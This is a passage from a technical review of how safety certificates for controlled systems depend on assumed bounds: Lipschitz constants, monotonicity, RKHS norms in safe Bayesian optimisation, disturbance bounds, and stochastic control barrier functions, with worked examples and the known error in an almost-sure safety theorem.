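If the model is known, verifiers that split the state space into boxes need no global Lipschitz constant. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also splits the boxes during training. On its largest test, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this made verification more than 11 times faster than with the previous best method, and the region from which the controller provably reaches its target was 164 times as large.

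### Replacing smoothness with order

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz assumption with monotonicity. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. The cart is monotone while it is clear of the wall. If one cart starts farther from the wall than another, with a velocity and an acceleration at least as high (counting motion away from the wall as positive), it is still farther away after one step.

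For a monotone system, one query can cover a whole box of states without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose higher values are more dangerous, as with the number of cars on each road in a traffic network, and the certificate B rises with every variable. The highest corner of the box then leads to the highest next state, where B is also highest. If B is acceptable at that next state, it is acceptable at the next state reached from anywhere in the box.

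If the method divides the state space in certain ways, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, far too many for a uniform grid. The method also requires that any state higher than an unsafe one be unsafe.

Monotonicity is still a structural assumption. Alavi and colleagues justify it by prior knowledge of the system, such as physical laws. A single pair of measurements in the wrong order can refute it, but no finite number can confirm it. But for a traffic network, it may be easier to defend than a particular value of L, because it concerns only the direction of an effect, not its size.

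### Plants that jump

Some plants have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose two carts move toward the wall at 2 metres per second, one from 0.199 metres away and the other from 0.201. After a tenth of a second, the first has hit the wall and is bouncing back at 1 metre per second, while the second is still approaching at 2. Their starting positions differ by 0.002 metres and their final velocities by 3 metres per second, a ratio of 1,500. If they start ten times closer together, still on either side of 0.2 metres, the ratio is 15,000, and it grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks.

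The bounce also breaks monotonicity, because the cart that started nearer the wall ends up with the higher velocity. For this cart, hitting the wall is a failure, but many machines make contact in normal operation. A walking robot's feet hit the ground at every step, and a gripper has to touch what it picks up. Switches can have the same effect, as when a relay turns on a motor at a threshold.

A soft bumper spreads the bounce over a short distance, so the Lipschitz constant is finite but still very large. With L = 3,000 and a margin of 0.1, the unit square needs 225 million check points instead of 625.

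A certificate V can also have jumps. Wang and colleagues set V to 1.2 on all unsafe states, regardless of the network's output there. The network's Lipschitz constant therefore does not limit how much V changes when a perturbation pushes the state into or out of the unsafe set, so the verifier has to check for such crossings directly.

If the designer knows where a jump occurs, they can divide the state space there, apply the covering argument separately on each side and add a condition for the jump. Anand and Zamani cite earlier barrier certificates for hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with jumps. Dividing the state space this way makes the jump's location another structural assumption. If contact happens a centimetre earlier than the model predicts, the proof will use check points on one side of the jump to certify states on the other.

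## Can a smoothness bound be established from data?

A covering proof needs a value of L at least as large as the true one. Without the plant's equations, an engineer's obvious option is to measure the plant at many states and see how steeply its response changes between them. This gives an estimate of L, but deriving an upper bound from it always requires a further assumption about the plant.

### The bump between the samples

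Suppose an engineer measures a function of one variable at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, without error, and reads zero every time. The function might be zero everywhere, or it might have a bump between 0.4 and 0.5 that rises with slope 10 to the midpoint and falls at the same rate. The midpoint is 0.05 from the nearest samples, so the bump is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 high. Both functions fit the data exactly, but L is 0 for the first and 10 for the second. A bump with slope 100 would be 5 high and would also fit the data exactly.

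Assuming that the function is smooth does not rule out a steep bump between samples, because a bump with rounded corners is smooth. Closer samples reduce how high a bump with a given slope can be, but they do not limit its slope. Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not help either, because any finite number of samples leaves gaps.

The slope between two exact samples cannot exceed L, so the largest observed slope is a lower bound on L. A single pair of samples can therefore refute a proposed constant, but data cannot confirm one, however many pairs are collected. With noise, even the lower bound can fail. If each reading can be wrong by 0.01, two readings taken 0.001 apart on a flat function can differ by 0.02, giving an apparent slope of 20. Knuth and colleagues point out that if the plant itself behaves randomly, the same input can produce two different outputs. The slope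 calculation then divides by zero, and the estimate has no upper limit.

The bump also limits how narrow a confidence band can be. A confidence band is a range around an estimated function that should contain the true function with high probability. A band that is valid for every function with slopes up to 10 has to contain both the flat line and the bump, because the data are the same for both. It must reach 0.5 at the midpoints even if the true function is flat. Narrowing the band requires assuming a smaller L.

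### What random samples can prove

Random samples can support the weaker conclusion that a slope bound holds for most pairs of states. Suppose 3,000 randomly drawn pairs all have slopes below some value L. If more than 0.1% of all pairs had steeper slopes, the chance of missing every one would be less than 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of pairs are steeper. Property testing, a branch of computer science, studies conclusions like this, which allow a property to fail on a small part of the inputs. A safety proof cannot allow such exceptions, because they might all lie at the edge of the safe set, where the margin is smallest.

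Bounding L over every state requires a further assumption, and in the one-dimensional example a limit on curvature is enough. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, then between two samples 0.1 apart it can exceed the average slope by at most 0.05M. L is therefore at most the largest slope between neighbouring samples plus 0.05M. But M is the Lipschitz constant of the slope, so samples cannot establish an upper bound on M for the same reason they cannot establish one on L.

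Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove how quickly the largest observed slope approaches L. To reveal the steepest slope, two samples have to fall close to the steepest point, one almost directly uphill of it and the other almost directly downhill. For n uniformly random samples in d dimensions, and for small enough δ, the largest observed slope is at least

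(1 − δ)L − C₀δ

with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)). Here κ depends on the dimension, and C₀ comes from the function's curvature near its steepest point. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples needed by 2 in one dimension and by 2,048 in six.

The theorem assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that the region spanned by the samples includes a part as steep as any outside it. Even then, the largest observed slope approaches L only from below. The user also cannot calculate how close that slope is to L, because C₀ and what counts as "small enough" depend on the unknown function.

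*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) does give a formula for the number of samples needed. Its method designs a controller for an unknown plant from recorded trajectories, which requires a bound on how quickly neighbouring trajectories spread apart. As in the covering argument, the method imposes a constraint only at the sampled states, with a margin proportional to a Lipschitz constant. With enough samples, the bound holds over the whole state space with a chosen confidence.

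Kazemi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier method whose model of the plant is always wrong on some small part of the state space. They use the Lipschitz constant to cover that part too. But they estimate the constant from data, so the stated confidence applies only if the estimate is high enough.

### Estimators that go beyond the largest slope

The largest observed slope is generally too low, so most estimators increase it. An old method, associated with Strongin, multiplies it by a safety factor. Chakrabarty and colleagues reject such estimates as provably unreliable. The bump example shows why, because the largest observed slope there is zero and multiplying it by a safety factor still gives zero.

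Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of a large batch of random numbers. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, record the steepest slope, and repeat this for many batches. As the batches grow, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three known shapes. One of the shapes, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end, and if the maxima follow it, that upper end is L.

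They fit this distribution to the recorded maxima, reject the fit if it fails a goodness-of-fit test, and add a margin for the uncertainty in the fitted upper end. The final estimate should exceed L with a chosen probability ρ. Their planner needs three such constants, so its overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 86% if ρ is 95%.

The method requires independent samples and a plant that does not behave randomly, and the probability ρ is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Real batches can miss a small steep region. Suppose only one pair in a million would reveal it, and the engineer draws 50 batches of 1,000 pairs. The chance that none of them reveals it is 95%. The fit then describes a function without the steep region, and the goodness-of-fit test cannot detect the omission because it compares the curve only with the recorded maxima.

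Chakrabarty and colleagues use a kernel density estimate instead. They calculate the slopes between all pairs of samples and fit a smooth curve to their distribution. The smoothing spreads each slope over a small range, so the curve extends a little beyond the largest slope observed. Their estimate of L is the highest slope at which the curve is still above a small threshold.

In tests on five functions of one variable, the estimate was too high, and therefore safe, in every one of 100 runs when there were at least 100 samples and the threshold was 0.01 or less. For one function with a true L of 8.378, the average estimate at a threshold of 0.01 was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. These results are encouraging for functions whose steep parts are wide enough to sample. But the theorem covers only the largest observed slope, so these tests are the only evidence that the density estimate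 exceeds L.

Other methods use local Lipschitz constants, since a function can be steep in one region and gentle in another. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) does this in a controller for a flexible aircraft wing, tested in simulation. During training, the method simulates the wing and stores commands that kept it within its limits. In operation, it averages the stored commands from nearby states, giving closer states more weight, and uses the constants to bound how far the resulting motion can differ from the motions those commands produced in training.

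Kostelac and colleagues first assume that the dynamics are smooth and locally Lipschitz, but this assumption does not specify the Lipschitz constants. They also assume that the full model is available during training. An engineer with that model can calculate constants for it or sample it as densely as necessary, but the results describe the model, and the real wing may respond more sharply.

### The RKHS norm in safe Bayesian optimisation

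Many guarantees that use Gaussian processes, including the one by Capone and colleagues, need a bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at points xᵢ, with weights aᵢ, then

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

An upper bound B on this norm rules out tall, narrow bumps much as a Lipschitz constant does.

Safe Bayesian optimisation uses such a bound to tune a controller on a real machine. Let f(x) be the controller's performance at setting x, and call a setting unsafe if f(x) is below a given threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings the engineer knows are safe. After each trial, a Gaussian process predicts the performance of every other setting as μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ is the estimate and σ its uncertainty. SafeOpt tries a new setting only if it can infer that the setting is safe from the lower ends of these ranges and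 a Lipschitz constant for f. For the ranges to be valid, β must equal B plus a term for measurement noise.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced this β with a guess, such as 2, 3 or 4. To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each.

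| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm set too low, at 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm set too high, at 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

On the worst function, the version with β fixed at 2 tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. No run did with the correct norm, but 1,338 did with a norm of 2.5. If that norm were right, the theorem would allow a failure rate of at most 1%, or about 100 runs. The average rate in that row is below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer tuning one machine has only one function.

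The last column shows why engineers cannot simply choose a very large norm. Even with the correct value, 30% of runs never started because the ranges were too wide for the algorithm to find a setting to try. Doubling the norm raised the share of runs that never started to 68%.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no way to derive the norm. They go through the known ways of expressing it:

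- For any kernel, one can calculate the norm from a function's values at finitely many points, but this gives only lower bounds, and it requires exact values.
- For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum of squared coefficients in a series expansion. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case in which anyone has turned realistic knowledge of a machine into a bound on this sum.
- For kernels that depend only on the difference between two points, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This gives a good intuition for what it measures, but no number.

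The smoothness bound is not connected to anything an engineer can measure or look up, so it is unclear what even a cautious guess would be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable bound.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound

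The 2024 paper proposes an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which changes only the rule for deciding which settings are safe. Suppose the algorithm tries a safe setting x and measures a performance of y, with an error of at most E. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and at a distance d from x it is at least y − E − L·d. LoSBO therefore adds a new setting to the safe set if

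y − E − L·d ≥ the safety threshold.

With a threshold of 0, a measurement of 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, every setting within 0.3 of x is safe. But if the true L is 4, performance at that distance could be as low as −0.3.

The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel, a wrong norm or an arbitrary β can slow the search but can no longer make it unsafe. If L and E are valid, the guarantee is also certain, not just probable.

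On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start. Its final choice also performed better, on average reaching 91% of the way from the threshold to the best possible performance, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. However, LoSBO lacks the proof of good exploration that SafeOpt has under suitable conditions.

Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true test functions and added 10%. Their experiments therefore show how well LoSBO works when L is correct, but not how often an engineer would choose a correct L. When they tested incorrect settings, they varied the kernel and its length scale, but not L.

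The case for LoSBO is that L is easier to know. Unlike an RKHS norm, a Lipschitz constant has a plain physical meaning, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. The original SafeOpt needs both a Lipschitz constant and a norm, so LoSBO removes one of its two smoothness assumptions. But LoSBO needs a hard limit on measurement noise, while SafeOpt can handle occasional large errors.

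### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. They instead estimate the RKHS norm from the data, starting with the norm of the function that the Gaussian process fits to the measurements. This norm approaches the true norm from below as the samples become denser, so on its own it would be too optimistic an estimate.

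To obtain a higher value, the method generates thousands of functions that match the measurements up to noise and vary randomly elsewhere. It averages their known norms, adds a statistical margin, and requires the bound B to be at least that large. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 with 5 samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

The theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true function's. Tokmak and colleagues concede that one can construct functions that break this assumption, especially functions that have a very large norm and few samples. The tall, narrow bump from the earlier argument is an example, since it has a large norm and the data don't show it.

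*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that replaces the average with a ranking. It assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If so, the true norm is unlikely to be larger than nearly all of 1,000 generated norms. The method sorts the generated norms, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining one as B. The experiments use settings that give 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. After allowing for noise, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 89%.

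This guarantee is much weaker than the 99% in the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, but it relies on the assumption about the distribution instead of a guess at the norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption amounts to having access to the process that generated the true function. They describe their random functions as an approximation of that process, and therefore as a form of prior belief. They add that a norm fixed in advance is also a prior belief, and one that does not improve as data arrive.

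The method can fairly be defended as an improvement on guessing, but its prior is narrower than it looks. Tokmak and colleagues build each function from 500 kernel functions with weights drawn mostly at random between −1 and 1, and note that the norm could be as large as 500. A norm that large would require the weights to be all 1 or all −1 and the kernel functions to be all in the same place. With independent random weights, the average squared norm is only 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13. If the true function had a norm of 100 but varied little across the sampled points, the method would probably set the norm bound B far too low.

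In a test on 200 functions, the method set the norm too low only twice, well within the 10% that the theorem allows. But the researchers made these test functions from random kernel functions too, so the test is weak evidence about functions of a different origin. The method also stayed safe in six robot simulations and in all 30 trials on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. In the simulations, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when its guessed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. These results suggest that the estimates are useful in practice, although trials on one pendulum are weak evidence about a probability of 89% across many machines.

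The 2025 paper repeats the objection to LoSBO that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as RKHS norms. This is true of estimation, since the bump makes both estimates fail. But Fiedler and colleagues propose to derive L from what the engineer already knows, not from trials on the machine, and sometimes the engineer knows enough. A designer who has the equations of a robot arm and limits on its masses can calculate how sharply its next state can change, whereas there is no comparable calculation for an RKHS norm.

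The advantage is smaller when the unknown function is a controller's performance rather than the plant's motion. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose next state is its current state multiplied by a. Starting from 1, the state shrinks toward zero if a = 0.9999 and grows without limit if a = 1.0001. After 50,000 steps, it is about 0.007 in the first case and about 148 in the second. Performance that depends on the final state therefore changes greatly over a tiny range of a. An engineer could calculate a valid L for this system, but it would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore beyond its starting point.

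### Samples from places not yet known to be safe

Behaviour tends to be roughest where the engineer cannot safely test. Tokmak and colleagues expect large norms especially in unsafe regions, for example where a controller becomes unstable. They therefore estimate a separate norm for each small cube around the settings already tried, so that roughness far away does not inflate the local estimates. But a cube must extend beyond the tried settings for the search to progress, and the estimate for the untried part still depends on the random functions.

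When no failure is acceptable, Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from data, because every measurement used for the estimate must already be safe, and LoSBO cannot determine which measurements are safe without L.

Suppose a machine's performance is 1 for settings from 0 to 0.5, then falls with slope 10, so that it drops below the safety threshold of 0 for settings above 0.6. An engineer tries settings from 0 to 0.4 and sees no change. To be cautious, the engineer assumes a slope of at most L = 1 and concludes from the measurement at 0.4 that every setting up to 1.4 is safe. In fact, every setting above 0.6 is unsafe. With the correct L of 10, the engineer would move from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.6, and stop there.

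The engineer needs an upper bound on the slope to know whether a step is small enough. With steps of 0.05, the trial at 0.55 reveals the drop while performance is still 0.5. But if the slope were 100, the same step would take performance from 1 to −4.

Records of earlier operation do not solve the problem either. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate L from such records, which avoids new and possibly dangerous trials, but their method assumes that the records include the steepest part of the plant's behaviour. Operators usually keep a plant away from states where it behaves violently, so this assumption is most doubtful near the edge of the safe set, where the certificate has to hold. A manufacturer can collect some of the missing data by deliberately driving prototypes past their limits, though some will break. The measurements then include unsafe states, but the states between measurements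 remain untested.

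## Where do disturbance bounds come from, and what holds when they are exceeded?

A disturbance bound is hard to confirm for the same reason as a smoothness bound, because the largest value observed shows only that the true maximum is at least that large. But a wrong disturbance bound can do less harm than a wrong Lipschitz constant. If the bound is too low, the plant often leaves the safe set by a small amount that an engineer can calculate.

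### The margin in the inequality

Suppose the plant obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d, where d is an unknown push of size at most D. The push changes h at the rate ∇h·d. The worst push points in the direction in which h falls fastest, and lowers h at the rate ‖∇h‖D. A robust CBF filter subtracts this amount:

∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ‖∇h‖D ≥ −α(h).

*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven published methods that fit this pattern, including those of Cohen and Taylor described earlier. The methods differ only in the term they subtract. One applies the full margin at the boundary of the safe set and a smaller margin further inside, which lets the plant use more of the set.

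For the cart, suppose the brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared and a tailwind can push it toward the wall at up to 1. At the boundary of the original safe set, the cart already needs full braking, so the designer has to recompute h as if the brakes delivered only 4. At a speed of 10 metres per second, this raises the stopping distance from 10 metres to 12.5. With an assumed tailwind of 5, the brakes might not slow the cart at all, so no state in which it moves toward the wall would be safe. Choosing a very large bound to be cautious can therefore leave the filter with no solution.

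The margin is harder to compute when the disturbance appears in an earlier derivative of h than the command does. *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to stay at least 10 metres behind another. The engine force appears only in the second derivative of the gap, but a disturbance can appear in the first. Differentiating again produces the disturbance's rate of change, so the usual method needs a bound on that as well. A random gust may change too abruptly to have a rate of change. Wang, Xiao and Zhang avoid this problem by replacing the disturbance with its worst case before differentiating the second time, so they need only the bound D.

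### Sources of the number

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) names three sources of such bounds: physical laws, manufacturers' datasheets, and identification experiments on the plant. For example, a datasheet might state the heaviest load a robot arm may carry, and aerodynamics limits the drag on a vehicle.

Disturbance bounds usually come from bounds on other physical quantities. Suppose a 2-kilogram drone has a frontal area of 0.1 square metres and a drag coefficient of 1. A wind of 10 metres per second pushes it with a force of about 6 newtons, which accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared. A wind of 15 metres per second more than doubles both the force and the acceleration. The drag formula gives the disturbance bound D only if someone has already limited the wind speed. An operator can set that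 limit by banning flights in stronger winds, which is easier to enforce than a limit on force.

An engineer can set the disturbance bound D from an identification experiment by recording how far the plant's motion differs from the model's prediction and choosing a value above the largest difference. This bound is specific to the plant, but also to the conditions during the recording. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) accepts identification experiments, prior knowledge, and physical limits as sources for a related bound on how fast a disturbance changes, and the theory takes the resulting number as given.

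In simulations, authors can choose the disturbance bound. Alan and colleagues assume that the horizontal force on a simulated pendulum never exceeds 2 newtons, then apply exactly 2 newtons in one direction and then the other, which is a sensible way to test the margin. Das, Wei and Burdick (2023) acknowledge in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* that such bounds may be difficult to estimate in practice. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes bounded disturbances with known bounds as uncommon in practice.

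### A push five times the assumed size

Xu and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee can hold when the disturbance is small enough. The system may leave the set where h ≥ 0, but it stays in a larger set where h ≥ −ε, and ε grows with the disturbance. Researchers now call this kind of property input-to-state safety.

For example, take a plant with dx/dt = u + d, the safe set x ≥ 0, h = x and α(h) = 2h. The designer assumes that |d| never exceeds 0.1, so the filter requires

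u ≥ 0.1 − 2x.

The true disturbance is a steady −0.5. If the learned controller keeps trying to move toward the boundary, the filter holds u at the lowest permitted value, and the plant obeys

dx/dt = (0.1 − 2x) − 0.5 = −0.4 − 2x.

This rate is zero at x = −0.2. Starting from x = 1, the state leaves the safe set after about 0.9 seconds and then approaches −0.2 without passing it. The original guarantee fails, but the state stays in the larger set x ≥ −0.2.

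In this example, the distance outside the safe set is the unmodelled part of the push divided by the gain, or 0.4/2. A gain of 20 would reduce it to 0.02, although high gains cause other problems when actuators are slow or weak. If the designer had assumed a bound of 1 instead of 0.1, the state would have settled at 0.25, which is safe but leaves part of the safe set unused.

Alan and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. In their pendulum simulations, the state left the safe set when the assumed disturbance bound was half the true one, and stayed in a smaller part of the set when the assumed bound was double the true one. Their formula gave a valid limit on h in both cases.

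A filter can also run without a value for D. Instead of ‖∇h‖D, it subtracts ‖∇h‖²/ε₀, where ε₀ is a positive number the designer chooses. The theorem then gives the size of the enlarged set for every D. In the example, ε₀ = 10 gives the same margin of 0.1, and the standard formula guarantees x ≥ −0.31 for a disturbance of 0.5. This bound is correct but looser than the −0.2 from the direct calculation. The designer still needs a bound on the disturbance to know how far outside the safe set the plant might go.

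Recent applications include *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Both model the disturbance as an error added to the command, so they cover only disturbances that the actuators could in principle cancel.

### When a small excess causes a large failure

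If x is a robot's distance from the edge of a platform, then x = −0.2 means the robot has fallen off. The calculation no longer applies, because a falling robot does not obey dx/dt = u + d. A designer could move the boundary of the safe set inward by 0.2, but choosing that distance requires knowing the true disturbance, and a designer who knew it could have used it in the margin from the start.

Actuator limits can also prevent the state from settling. To hold the state at −0.2, the filter needs a command of 0.5. If the hardware can deliver at most 0.4, the filter reaches this limit at x = −0.15, where the plant is still moving outward at 0.1 per second. Beyond that point the filter has no solution. Even if the system keeps applying 0.4, the state keeps moving outward for as long as the push lasts.

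These limits appear in the theorem by Xu and colleagues, which applies only to disturbances below some size k and requires the enlarged set to stay inside the region where the CBF inequality holds. They prove that k exists but give no formula for it. The cart's h leaves no room to enlarge the set, because the cart cannot recover once it is inside its stopping distance. If the cart starts on the boundary, an unmodelled tailwind that cancels a fifth of its braking makes it crash, as weak brakes did.

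### Noise without a bound

Some models of disturbances have no largest value. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* points out that they arise naturally when a robot estimates its position with standard tools such as a Kalman filter. In continuous time, the usual model is Brownian motion, written W. Its change over t seconds follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t, and does not depend on what happened before. The plant then obeys

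dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW,

where σ sets the strength of the noise.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the CBF theorem to such plants. The condition is that, wherever h > 0, some command satisfies

∇h·(f + g u) + ½ tr(σᵀ ∇²h σ) ≥ −h.

The left side is the average rate of change of h. Its second term appears because noise changes the average value of a curved function. According to the theorem, if the controller always satisfies this condition, the system stays in the safe set for all time with probability one.

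*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed with a one-line example that the theorem is false. (Clark co-wrote both papers.) The plant is pure Brownian motion, dx = dW, with h = x. On average h does not change, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which is true for every positive x. But Brownian motion can go negative, and x then leaves the safe set. If it starts at x = 1, the probability that it has left is about 32% after 1 second and 92% after 100 seconds, and it approaches 100%.

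The condition does not prevent this because it limits only the average rate of change. A zero rate of change at the boundary keeps the state inside when there is no noise, but with noise, a state at the boundary whose average rate of change is zero is about as likely to move out as in. A verifier would not have caught the problem, because the inequality does hold everywhere and the mistake was in the theorem that connected it to safety.

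The example has no control input, but the theorem also fails when one is added. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result. They studied the system dx = (u₀ + u)dt + c dW, where u₀ is the original command and u is the filter's correction. If u₀ drives the state toward the unsafe region, a filter that enforces the condition sets u = −u₀ at the boundary, which leaves only the noise, and the noise can carry the state out of the safe set.

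### The error in the proof

The proof fixes a small positive level θ and divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses it. It then shows by induction over the intervals that h stays above a comparison process.

This argument holds for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. They would if h took a while to return after each crossing, but once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any period afterwards, however short. In their example, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times after the start are equal with probability one. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many intervals of zero length and never gets past the first crossing.

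So and colleagues cite five papers from 2021 to 2023 that used the incorrect guarantee. Their subjects include optimal control with deep learning, networks of cooperating agents, and robots whose state is uncertain. The methods may still reduce the risk of failure, but the claims of safety with probability one need a different proof.

### A correction that needs unlimited force

Clark's original paper had a second theorem, which used a function B that grows to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h. Its proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different proof that works. Rewriting the result in terms of h gives a corrected condition:

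m − s²/h ≥ −h² α₃(h).

Here m is the average rate of change of h (the left side of the original condition), s is the strength of the noise in h, and α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. The new term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero. With s = 1 and α₃(h) = h, h has to rise at an average rate of about 10 when h = 0.1, about 100 when h = 0.01, and about 1,000 when h = 0.001.

The push also has to grow fast enough near the boundary. So and colleagues show that for constant noise, h can still reach zero with a push of 1/√h, even though this push also becomes infinite at the boundary. If s = 1, a push of 1/(2h) is enough to keep h from reaching zero.

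*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) considers a plant that has to stay below x = 1. Without noise, a bounded command is enough to keep it there. With noise, the command required by the method that uses 1/h goes to minus infinity as x approaches 1, which no motor can deliver. The exception is noise that fades to zero at the boundary, which Nishimura and Hoshino describe as a very restrictive requirement.

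An engineer who uses this noise model, with noise that persists at the boundary and actuators that have limits, cannot claim safety with probability one for all time. This does not mean that every real plant will eventually fail, because real disturbances also have limits.

The alternative is to claim a probability of safety over a limited period. Wang, Meng and colleagues derive a lower bound on this probability under a condition like Clark's. The bound starts at h(x₀)/c, where x₀ is the starting state and c is the maximum value of h, and decays exponentially as the run gets longer. If the plant starts where h is half its maximum, the bound is at most 50%. They propose a stricter condition, under which h must not fall on average, to keep the bound from decaying to zero.

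*StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) presents software that searches for another kind of certificate for plants that move in steps, a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most η on the starting states. If B rises by no more than β per step on average, the standard bound on the probability of failure within N steps is η + βN. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, the plant stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 98%. After 9,900 steps, or 16.5 minutes at ten steps per second, the bound on failure reaches 100% and the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

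These results do not require a hard limit on the disturbance, but they assume a particular noise distribution. If the real noise is stronger or has more extreme values than assumed, the calculated probability can be too high.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

A fixed bound has to cover the worst-case disturbance at all times, even when the actual disturbance is small. A disturbance observer estimates the current disturbance by comparing the plant's motion with the model's prediction, so the filter needs a margin only for the estimation error. In a cruise-control simulation by Wang, Xiao and Zhang, an observer-based filter kept a safe distance and was less conservative than their own filter with a worst-case margin.

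The error in the estimate depends on how fast the disturbance changes. Fikri proves that, once the effect of the starting error has died away, the error is at most

ω/λ + κw,

where ω bounds the disturbance's rate of change, λ is the observer's gain, w bounds the remaining error in the model, and κ says how strongly that error affects the estimate. If the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 per second and λ is 10, the first term is 0.05. Raising λ to 100 reduces it to 0.005 but does not change the second term. The guarantee excludes errors in the input matrix and measurement noise, unless an engineer can express their effects as part of w.

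Adding such an observer to the settling example shows what happens when the rate bound is wrong. Suppose ω = 0.5, λ = 10 and the rest of the model is exact, so the filter uses a margin of 0.05. With no disturbance, the state settles at 0.025. Then d jumps instantly from 0 to −0.5, which no finite rate bound allows. The state falls to about −0.008 after 0.2 seconds, then returns to the safe set as the observer catches up. This is much better than staying near −0.2, but at the edge of a platform even this small excursion could be too far.

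Fikri tested the filter on a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot, using sixteen extreme combinations of model errors. The filter always had a solution and kept the robot within its limits. However, it used up to 1.173 of the available 1.18 newton-metres of torque, and at one point the range of safe torques was only 0.007 newton-metres wide. A disturbance slightly faster than the assumed bound allows might therefore have left no safe command.

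Other estimators need similar constants. *Robust safety design for strict-feedback nonlinear systems* (2025) assumes a known constant to limit its observer's error. Das and colleagues assume both a maximum size and a Lipschitz constant for the unmodelled part of the dynamics, which may depend on the state and the command. Their proof uses the Lipschitz constant as a limit on how fast this part changes over time. That step needs a further condition, because the rate also depends on how fast the state and the command change, so a filter that changes its command abruptly could itself break the limit.

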